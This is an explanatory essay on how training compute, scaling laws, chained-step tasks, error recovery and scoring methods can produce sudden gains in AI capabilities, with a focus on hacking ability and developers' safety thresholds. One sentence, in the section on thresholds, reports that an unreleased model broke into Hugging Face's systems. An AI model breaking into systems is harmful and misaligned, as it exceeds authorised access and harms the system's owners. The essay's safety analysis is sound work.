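# Training compute and sudden gains in dangerous AI capabilities

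## What training compute is, and what counts as a capability jump

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a five followed by 26 zeros. Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of regularly updated estimates from the research institute Epoch AI.

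More compute has generally produced better models, and most of the improvement has been gradual. But some abilities have appeared abruptly, especially in computer security. This is a safety problem because a developer that does not anticipate an ability may not have safeguards ready for it. Whether a tenfold increase in compute could cause an abrupt gain depends on what the compute is used for and on what "abrupt" means, since the word has at least three meanings here.

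### How a model is made, and where the computation goes

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text and code through the model. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The average error is called the loss, and lower is better. Pretraining produces what is called the base model.

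Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters during training takes about four more. Total compute C is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this estimate with a more careful count for six model sizes and found the two within about 10% of each other.

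A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Post-training gets it to do so. Developers train the model further on examples of good responses and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Until recently, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to get useful gains from much larger amounts of post-training, in what the industry calls reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance, though it calls the number rough and says that it varies with the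 benchmark. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training gives the same performance as $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the older post-training.

Using a trained model also takes computation, called test-time compute, for every token the model reads or writes. The parameters no longer change, so each token takes only about two operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters that works through a million tokens on a hard problem uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If it had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, its training run would have used about four million times as much. A single task therefore takes little compute compared with training, but a longer run can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Testers often cap the number of tokens for this reason, and when two models are tested with different caps, the difference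 in their scores partly reflects the caps.

Running models for all users takes a lot of compute in total. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute to run its models and about $5 billion on compute for research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says the split was roughly even by 2025. It also repeats an earlier estimate that most of the 2024 research money went to experiments rather than final training runs. Training compute usually counts only the run that produced the model, so it leaves those experiments out. If a big model writes practice material for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the big model's training.

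### What a tenfold increase does to the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looked for a formula that would give the final pretraining loss, L. They settled on this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many sentences could continue in several ways. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training on limited data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The last two terms together are the reducible loss, because more compute can reduce them.

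Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should instead grow equally. Since compute is proportional to N × D, each would grow by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model four times as large trained with the same compute.

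*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found a problem with the constants in the original 2022 paper. It reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got different numbers. The discrepancy came partly from rounding and partly from the original fitting software stopping too early, and a lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed the software problem. The original fit implied an ideal of about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 2022 paper's two other methods and the ratio of 20 used to train Chinchilla. The new fit gives about 20.

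For the tenfold step the correction turns out not to matter much. Starting from Chinchilla and multiplying both N and D by 3.16 (to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens) gives the following:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Reducible loss, before and after | 0.247 → 0.175 | 0.157 → 0.104 |
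| Fall in reducible loss | 29% | 34% |
| Total loss, before and after | 1.937 → 1.865 | 1.974 → 1.921 |

Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, or a third on the better constants. On the second set of constants, the total loss falls by less than 3%, so the geometric average of the probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 13.9% to 14.6%. That change alone doesn't suggest a sudden ability to break into computers. If a jump comes from pretraining compute, something must turn this small, smooth change into a sudden change in what the model can do.

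The formula's equal division between size and data looks solid. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the reconstruction by a different method and again found that size should grow as roughly the square root of compute, though with an error range more than forty times as wide as the original paper's. The formula seems less reliable for predicting the loss of much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it describes the original data well but becomes less accurate as the gap in compute widens between the fitted models and the predicted one. The largest known runs used nearly a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, so the 30% is a guide to the general pattern, not a measurement of any current model.

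Many developers also deliberately depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't optimize anything else. A smaller model trained on far more text takes more compute to train to a given loss, but less to run each time someone uses it.

### Effective compute

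Effective compute accounts for both the number of operations used in training and improvements in training methods. It is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to reach the same result, which equals the physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency over that method. For example, if a new technique reaches the same loss with half the operations, its effective compute is twice its physical compute.

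GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, makes a convenient starting point. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that put its training at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, and an estimate that the later H100 chip is about three times as good. A developer could then get a tenfold gain in any of these ways:

- **Chips alone:** about 83,000 H100s for the same number of days, with the same methods.
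- **Algorithms alone:** the same 25,000 A100s, with methods that need a tenth of the operations.
- **Both:** 25,000 H100s, which triples the physical compute, and methods about 3.3 times as efficient.

Only the first of these would raise a count of operations by a full factor of ten. At Epoch's rate of fivefold a year, physical compute takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. Efficiency growth is harder to estimate. The blogger tmychow assumed fourfold a year in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which would give a factor of ten in 20 months. If both rates held, effective compute would grow tenfold in about nine months.

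Effective compute depends on which result is used for the comparison. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten on mathematics problems may save much less on other tasks, so a model does not have a single amount of effective compute. Claims about effective compute are only as reliable as the test used for the conversion.

### How much compute the main models used

Developers rarely publish training compute figures any more, so outsiders estimate them. When enough is known about a model, Epoch AI calculates compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. Otherwise, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates made from benchmark scores can't be used to show that compute explains performance,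 because the method relies on that relationship.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 10²¹ | Transformer's comparison with a 10²⁷ run |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 6 × parameters × tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from hardware and duration |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, low precision |
| GPT-5 | no figure; probably below GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI |
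| GPT-6 Astra | no figure | |

Up to GPT-4, each generation used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. The table's figure for GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model that many people found disappointing, is doubtful. Epoch AI says elsewhere that it has better evidence about the chips OpenAI used than about the operation count, and estimates that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. If those chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, a typical assumption, the run took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute, compared with the three times implied by the table.

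The fivefold annual growth in training compute comes mostly from higher spending. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these increases multiply compute by a little over five each year. On a fixed budget, better chips alone would take nearly six years to increase compute tenfold.

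But the trend describes the models trained with the most compute, which have not always been the best. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute.

There is almost no public information about the training compute of 2026 models. In the middle of the year, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that also matters for European regulation, includes no 2026 models. Even GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that drew attention for its hacking ability, are missing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.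 If he was right, every 2026 model used less than 50 times as much compute as GPT-4. But that is a forecast, and any claim that a particular 2026 model had ten times the compute of its predecessor is either a guess or based on inside information.

### Dangerous-capability thresholds

Several developers have safety policies that set capability levels at which they must add protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

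For example, a model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find unreported flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

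OpenAI runs tests to find out whether a model may have reached the level. An internal group of its leaders weighs the results and makes a recommendation, and management decides, so the outcome doesn't depend on a test score alone. The threshold can also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

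### Three meanings of "jump"

People use the word "jump" for a gain that is abrupt against scale, abrupt against time, or large enough to cross a threshold, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one of these to another. An invented example keeps them apart. Suppose that a hacking test has 100 tasks, and that models have normally gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute and 10 points a year. A safety policy sets its threshold at 50. Three companies now replace their old models:

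| New model | Compute, against the old model | Time since the old model | Score, old → new | Gain expected from compute | Gain expected from time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 times | 3 years | 10 → 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Birch | 1,000 times | 1 year | 10 → 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Cedar | 10 times | 1 year | 45 → 55 | 10 | 10 |

Alder shows a jump relative to scale, because its score rose three times as much as its extra compute would suggest. But it took three years to arrive, so a chart of scores by date would have shown nothing unusual. This kind of jump is closest to what researchers call an emergent ability, which is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable from the smaller ones.

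Birch's score jumps when plotted against time because compute suddenly increased a thousandfold. Somebody who knew about that increase would have predicted the score exactly, but somebody looking only at dates would have been shocked.

Cedar does neither, but it is the only one of the three that triggers new safeguards. Its gain was ordinary but started just below the policy's threshold. If the threshold had been 60, Cedar would not have triggered the safeguards.

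Real models can jump in two or all three of these senses at once, and they rarely come with data this clean. To show a jump against scale, a researcher needs several models made by the same method at different sizes, but companies nearly always change the method between releases. For example, if Epoch is right that post-training helped the first reasoning models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would have, those models would look just like Alder on a chart of scores against pretraining compute, even though the cause was a new training method.

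## Why smooth improvement in prediction can produce a sudden gain in ability

Training with ten times the compute raises the typical probability a model gives the correct next token by less than one percentage point. This small average change can hide a large gain in ability, because a model's misunderstandings affect only the reducible loss, which is a small part of the total. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers know at once that "they" refers to the councilmen, but language models from around 2016 were split about evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators. Learning to resolve such pronouns is useful, but it barely changes the average loss because few tokens depend on it.

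A small fall in loss can therefore come with a large gain in ability, but this doesn't explain why the gain would be sudden. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and they disagree about whether anything inside the model changes suddenly.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose that a task needs 32 steps in a row, as one simulated cyberattack used to test Claude Mythos Preview does. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the task, the chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and the chance of getting through all 32 is p^32. Now suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error per step:

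| Compute | Error per step | Success on the 32-step task | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 10× | 5% | 19% | 14 steps |
| 100× | 2.5% | 44% | 27 steps |
| 1,000× | 1.25% | 67% | 55 steps |
| 10,000× | 0.6% | 82% | 111 steps |

The error falls at a steady rate, but the success rate on the whole task rises by 16 percentage points, then 25, 22 and 15. An even smaller model, with an error rate of 20%, would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost no success for a long time and then a rapid rise.

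The task length in the last column doubles with each row, without a sudden jump. It is the length at which a model succeeds with probability s, calculated as ln(s)/ln(p), a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The jump appears only when the tester picks one length and gives no credit for finishing part of the task. Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that all-or-nothing scoring explains many reported jumps.

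The assumption that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error is also generous. Under the loss formula from the previous section, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the reducible loss. If the error per step also fell by 30% each time, success would rise from 3% to 10%, 20% and then 33% with successive tenfold increases, and it would take nearly four of them to match the gain shown in the table after two. Errors on a hacking task may not fall in proportion to the loss at all.

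Sinha and colleagues tested how models handle many steps in a row on a task that needs hardly any knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones. So models that do equally well on a single step can perform very differently on a long task.

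The experiment also undermined the formula's assumption that steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, because accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and making the models bigger didn't fix this. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and they could do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add up more than about six numbers, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. That gain came from post-training and extra test-time compute, not a larger model.

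If chained steps explain a jump, the individual steps should improve gradually, and their success rates multiplied together should roughly match the success rate on the whole task. A jump within a single step would need another explanation.

### Recovering from mistakes

The formula also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. The next table uses the same error rates as before. In the middle column, the agent repairs half of its errors at every size. In the last column, the share it repairs rises with compute, from none to 50%, 80% and 90%.

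| Compute | No recovery | Repairs half of its errors | Repairs a growing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3% | 19% | 3% |
| 10× | 19% | 44% | 44% |
| 100× | 44% | 67% | 85% |
| 1,000× | 67% | 82% | 96% |

A fixed ability to recover from mistakes shifts the whole curve one row earlier without changing its shape. If that ability improves, the curve becomes much steeper, because the agent makes fewer mistakes and also corrects a larger share of them.

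*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a more realistic version in which a mistake does not end the task immediately. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% are still going. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much difference recovery alone can make.

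Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents doing office and web tasks and found that the agents repaired 725 of them without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered about 20 percentage points more often than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the two models differ in more than compute. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that after a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never solved the task, as judged by other language models. Both findings can be right, because an agent can repair one error and still fail at the task.

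Agents seem to have a lot of room to improve at acting on evidence of errors. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents had seen evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A model that acted on such evidence more often could get much better at long tasks without learning anything new about the subject.

Researchers disagree about how success falls with task length for real agents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that it fell roughly as the simple formula predicts in 28 of 36 pairings of model and task. In the other eight, it dropped sharply at some critical length. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success fell faster than the formula predicts for most models. For example, Qwen3 30B solved 76% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22% of those. One possible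 reason is that agents persist with a wrong idea once they have it.

The research organisation METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, which would mean that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk falls as the task proceeds.

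The size of a jump in ability depends on whether the risk of failure is constant or declining. If an agent has a 3% chance of success on a task and its time horizon doubles three times, a constant risk means that its chance rises to 19%, then 43%, then 66%. With the declining risk that Ord now favours, it rises to only 11%, 23% and 38%.

But METR's curves may not settle the question. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce a curve that looks like the result of a declining risk. In that case, the average score over many tasks would rise gently, while the score on any particular task could still rise sharply. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. Zhao's analysis of such runs in METR's older data is evidence against a declining risk for five leading models, but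 it depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and the newer data give no clear answer.

### Skills learned one at a time

In the chain account, every step improves gradually. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that models learn in indivisible pieces, called quanta. Each quantum is a fact, a procedure or a basic skill that the model has either learned or not. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

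The loss curve is smooth because it averages over many pieces. Suppose the k-th most useful piece appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). Once a model has learned the first n pieces, its remaining reducible loss comes from the rarer ones, whose combined frequency shrinks roughly as 1/n^α. The loss therefore falls smoothly as n grows, even though the model learns each piece all at once.

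The exponent α appears to be small. The researchers measured it at 0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly available language models. If the number of pieces a model can hold grows in proportion to its number of parameters, a model ten times as large would learn ten times as many pieces, but its loss would fall by only about 17%.

They built an artificial task to show that this could work. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one the network had to tell whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. Small networks learned only the common ones, and larger networks learned more of the rare ones. On each subtask, the networks went from failure to success at a particular size or amount of data, while the average loss fell smoothly.

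The evidence from real language is less clear. When Michaud's team followed individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many pieces. They also acknowledge that learning might be gradual, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size. If several runs at each size showed a steady average improvement on the tokens that seemed to improve abruptly, that would be strong evidence against their model of learning.

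Later work partly supports this account. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews research showing that splitting a language model's loss by groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that the average hides. It also cites evidence that models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them, so frequency alone can't determine the order of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace. In the quantization model, a skill that comes up half as often takes twice as long to learn. The two models also differ on whether loss falls faster with more parameters or with more training steps. According to the paper, published results are closer to the Domino model, although neither model fits them fully.

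If a skill's frequency in the training data matters as much as Michaud and colleagues assume, a developer could get a model to learn a hacking skill with less compute by adding more security text to that data. A chart of scores against compute would then show a jump caused by the change in data rather than by added compute.

### Combining skills

Most difficult tasks need several skills at once. Arora and Goyal treat each passage of text as requiring a random set of skills, and they test understanding with multiple-choice questions about it. Their central assumption is that mistakes on these questions rise and fall with the reducible loss.

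They prove from this that when the reducible loss halves, the guaranteed level of competence at pairs of skills rises to the previous level for single skills. After another halving, the guaranteed level for combinations of four reaches that same level. Competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Test scores on combinations can still rise by more points, because they start lower. If a model's success rate on single skills rises from 80% to 90%, and the skills succeed or fail independently, its success rate on sets of four rises from 41% to 66%.

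Ten thousand skills form about 400 trillion different sets of four, far too many for all of them to appear in the training text. A model that is competent at even a tenth of these sets must be combining skills in ways that don't appear in its training text. A developer therefore can't rule out a dangerous ability by checking that no training document demonstrates it.

The theorem is a weak explanation of sudden jumps, though. Under the scaling law Arora and Goyal use, halving the reducible loss takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, or a hundred times the compute. Getting from single skills to combinations of 32 takes five halvings, or about ten billion times the compute. The theorem sets only a minimum for progress, so real progress could be much faster, but Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Their theory also can't predict how quickly the loss will fall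 in a particular field, such as computer security. Evidence that loss kept falling while models failed to get better at new combinations of skills would count against the theory.

### Abrupt changes during training

Some changes inside a network do seem to happen suddenly. For example, Michaud and colleagues recount Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads form in a distinct transition during training. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

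Another example is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. A network trained repeatedly on the same small dataset first memorises the answers and does badly on new examples. Much later, it suddenly starts getting the new examples right, because it has learned the general rule.

A sudden improvement in results can follow a long build-up. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) studied networks that saw each training example only once, so they could not memorise the examples first. The networks gradually developed useful internal features while still performing poorly, then abruptly mastered the whole task. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which each skill follows an S-curve during training, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. If the fast phase is short compared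 with the whole training run, the skill appears to arrive suddenly.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a language model with only 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. They report a distinct point at which the model went from producing fragments to producing coherent words. The change was visible in statistics about the model's vocabulary but not in its loss. This is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, since it comes from one tiny model learning to form words.

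All of these changes happen during a training run, whereas a model and its larger successor are compared after their runs have finished. A transition causes a jump between the two models only if the smaller model's run ends before the transition and the larger model's run continues past it. A developer could check for this by testing copies of the larger model saved at frequent intervals during training. Steady improvement from copy to copy would be evidence against a sudden transition.

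### Telling the explanations apart

When a task requires chained steps or a combination of skills, the underlying ability can improve smoothly, and performance jumps because the task succeeds only if every part goes right. With discrete skills or a transition in training, the ability itself changes abruptly. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities of large networks are genuinely emergent and that predicting when one will appear is practically impossible. The claim about prediction seems too strong for cases where the underlying ability improves smoothly, because the success rate on individual steps gives some warning.

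The two kinds of change can also combine. Suppose a model succeeds 97.5% of the time on each of 31 steps of a task but only 10% of the time on the one remaining step. It would then complete the task in about 5% of attempts. If the next model reaches 97.5% on that step and improves at nothing else, its success rate on the task rises to 44%. On a chart, this could look like a general improvement in reliability. Examining the failed runs would reveal the difference, because most of the older model's failures would be at the same step.

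Either kind of sudden gain can take a model across a safety threshold without warning. If the threshold is 40% success on the 32-step task, the model in the first table crosses it when its error per step falls from 5% to 2.5%. The model with the missing skill crosses it when it learns that skill. Since developers usually compare a few finished models, they may see only a low score followed by a high one.

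### Why computer security may be especially exposed

Computer security may be unusually prone to sudden gains in AI ability, though the evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. An attack on a company's network often requires a long series of steps, such as getting in, taking control of a machine, stealing passwords and using them to reach another machine. An attacker who completes most of these steps may still gain nothing. A model can also often check its own work, for example by testing whether a password opens an account.

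Clear feedback should help an agent recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's study of time horizons, found that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones but still struggled where feedback was unclear. Automatic checking also helps with post-training because, as Ord points out, reinforcement learning works best when software can score the attempts. A jump in hacking ability could therefore come more from reinforcement learning than from a larger pretraining run.

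Being able to tell which attempts worked also makes it worthwhile to try many times. A model with an error rate of 20% per step has an 8% chance of completing the 32-step task at least once in 100 independent attempts, while a model with an error rate of 10% has a 97% chance. Repeated attempts make the jump earlier and much sharper.

However, real attempts are not independent. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time, compared with the expected 60% or so if the runs had been independent. Trying again helps less when a model keeps failing at the same thing. Outside a test environment, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders or lock the account, so some mistakes can't be repaired.

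If the hypothesis is right, similar jumps should appear in other long tasks with clear feedback, such as writing software that has to pass tests. They should be rarer in laboratory biology, where it can take days to find out whether a step worked. If models improved just as abruptly on short security exercises as on long attacks, the number of steps could not be the main cause of the jumps.

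## Experiments with families of models trained at different sizes

A model family is a set of models trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Giving every member the same tests is the most direct way to look for sudden gains in capability as models get larger, though factors other than size are never perfectly controlled. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, but Google's LaMDA models were trained on between 132 billion and 674 billion. The best-known studies of this kind date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by today's standards.

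### The original claim

The definition of emergent abilities in the first section comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Scores for such an ability stay close to random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above it. The paper gathered published results from GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, among others.

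Many of the paper's examples came from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 of these tasks by hand, labelling 67 as emergent and 58 as smoothly improving. On another 45, no model did better than guessing. The last 40 fitted none of these groups, in some cases because the task had too few questions. They acknowledged that deciding whether a result is "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement. They found no clear pattern in which tasks were emergent. Arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples of emergence, but a relatively low share of the arithmetic tasks were emergent.

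One of those early examples was adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the addition scores as 1% at about 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell when a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. But Google then got above-chance results by scaling up PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion. Training compute rose from 2.9 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a roughly ninefold increase.

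It is hard to tell how sudden any of these rises was, because the models in a family were often far apart. These are the gaps between the two largest models in each:

| Family | Parameters, second-largest → largest | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 69 billion → 137 billion | 5 times |
| PaLM | 62 billion → 540 billion | 9 times |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion → 175 billion | 14 times |
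| Gopher | 7.1 billion → 280 billion | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion → 70 billion | 66 times |

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7.1 billion parameters scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The largest models in both families did much better. Nobody trained models of the sizes in between, so the results don't show whether scores would rise steadily with size or jump at some point.

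### Whether the scoring creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Their main example is addition with an L-digit answer. They assume that the loss on each digit falls as a power of the number of parameters N, so the chance of getting one digit right is exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. If the test gives credit only when every digit is right, accuracy is roughly that chance raised to the power L, as with the chain of steps in the previous section.

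This formula fits the GPT-3 addition scores surprisingly well. It implies that −ln(accuracy) falls by the same fraction with each doubling of model size. Accuracy rose from 1% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters to 8% for the one with 13 billion, so −ln(accuracy) fell from 4.6 to 2.5, or about 47% per doubling. Continuing at that rate up to 175 billion parameters gives 0.24, which means an accuracy of 79%. The real model scored 80%. Some of this agreement is luck, because if the 6.7-billion-parameter model's true score was anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, the prediction could be anywhere from 71% to 87%. But even a rise from 8% to 80% doesn't require a sudden change inside the model.

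Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the researchers gave credit only for a fully correct answer, performance jumped on answers with four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

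A short test can also make a weak model look incapable. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time would get a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it would have a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right. When the researchers generated more questions, they found that every model was above chance on both tasks and that accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

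Schaeffer and his colleagues could not run other companies' models, so they reanalysed the published BIG-Bench results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in simple image-recognition networks. Accuracy on single images rose steadily with network size, but scores rose abruptly with size when a network got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

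Another problem is that researchers could look for a jump in many places. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to only 88,000. Even with 88,000 combinations, some would show a jump by chance.

### Why a smoother score doesn't settle the matter

The 2023 paper claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models can't have them. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One difficulty is that a smooth score can improve for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

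Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answer fell with size even among models whose accuracy was no better than guessing. That seems to support the idea of hidden, gradual progress, but on the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong answers fell too. Larger models were generally giving less extreme probabilities, and they began to separate right answers from wrong ones only at a certain size.

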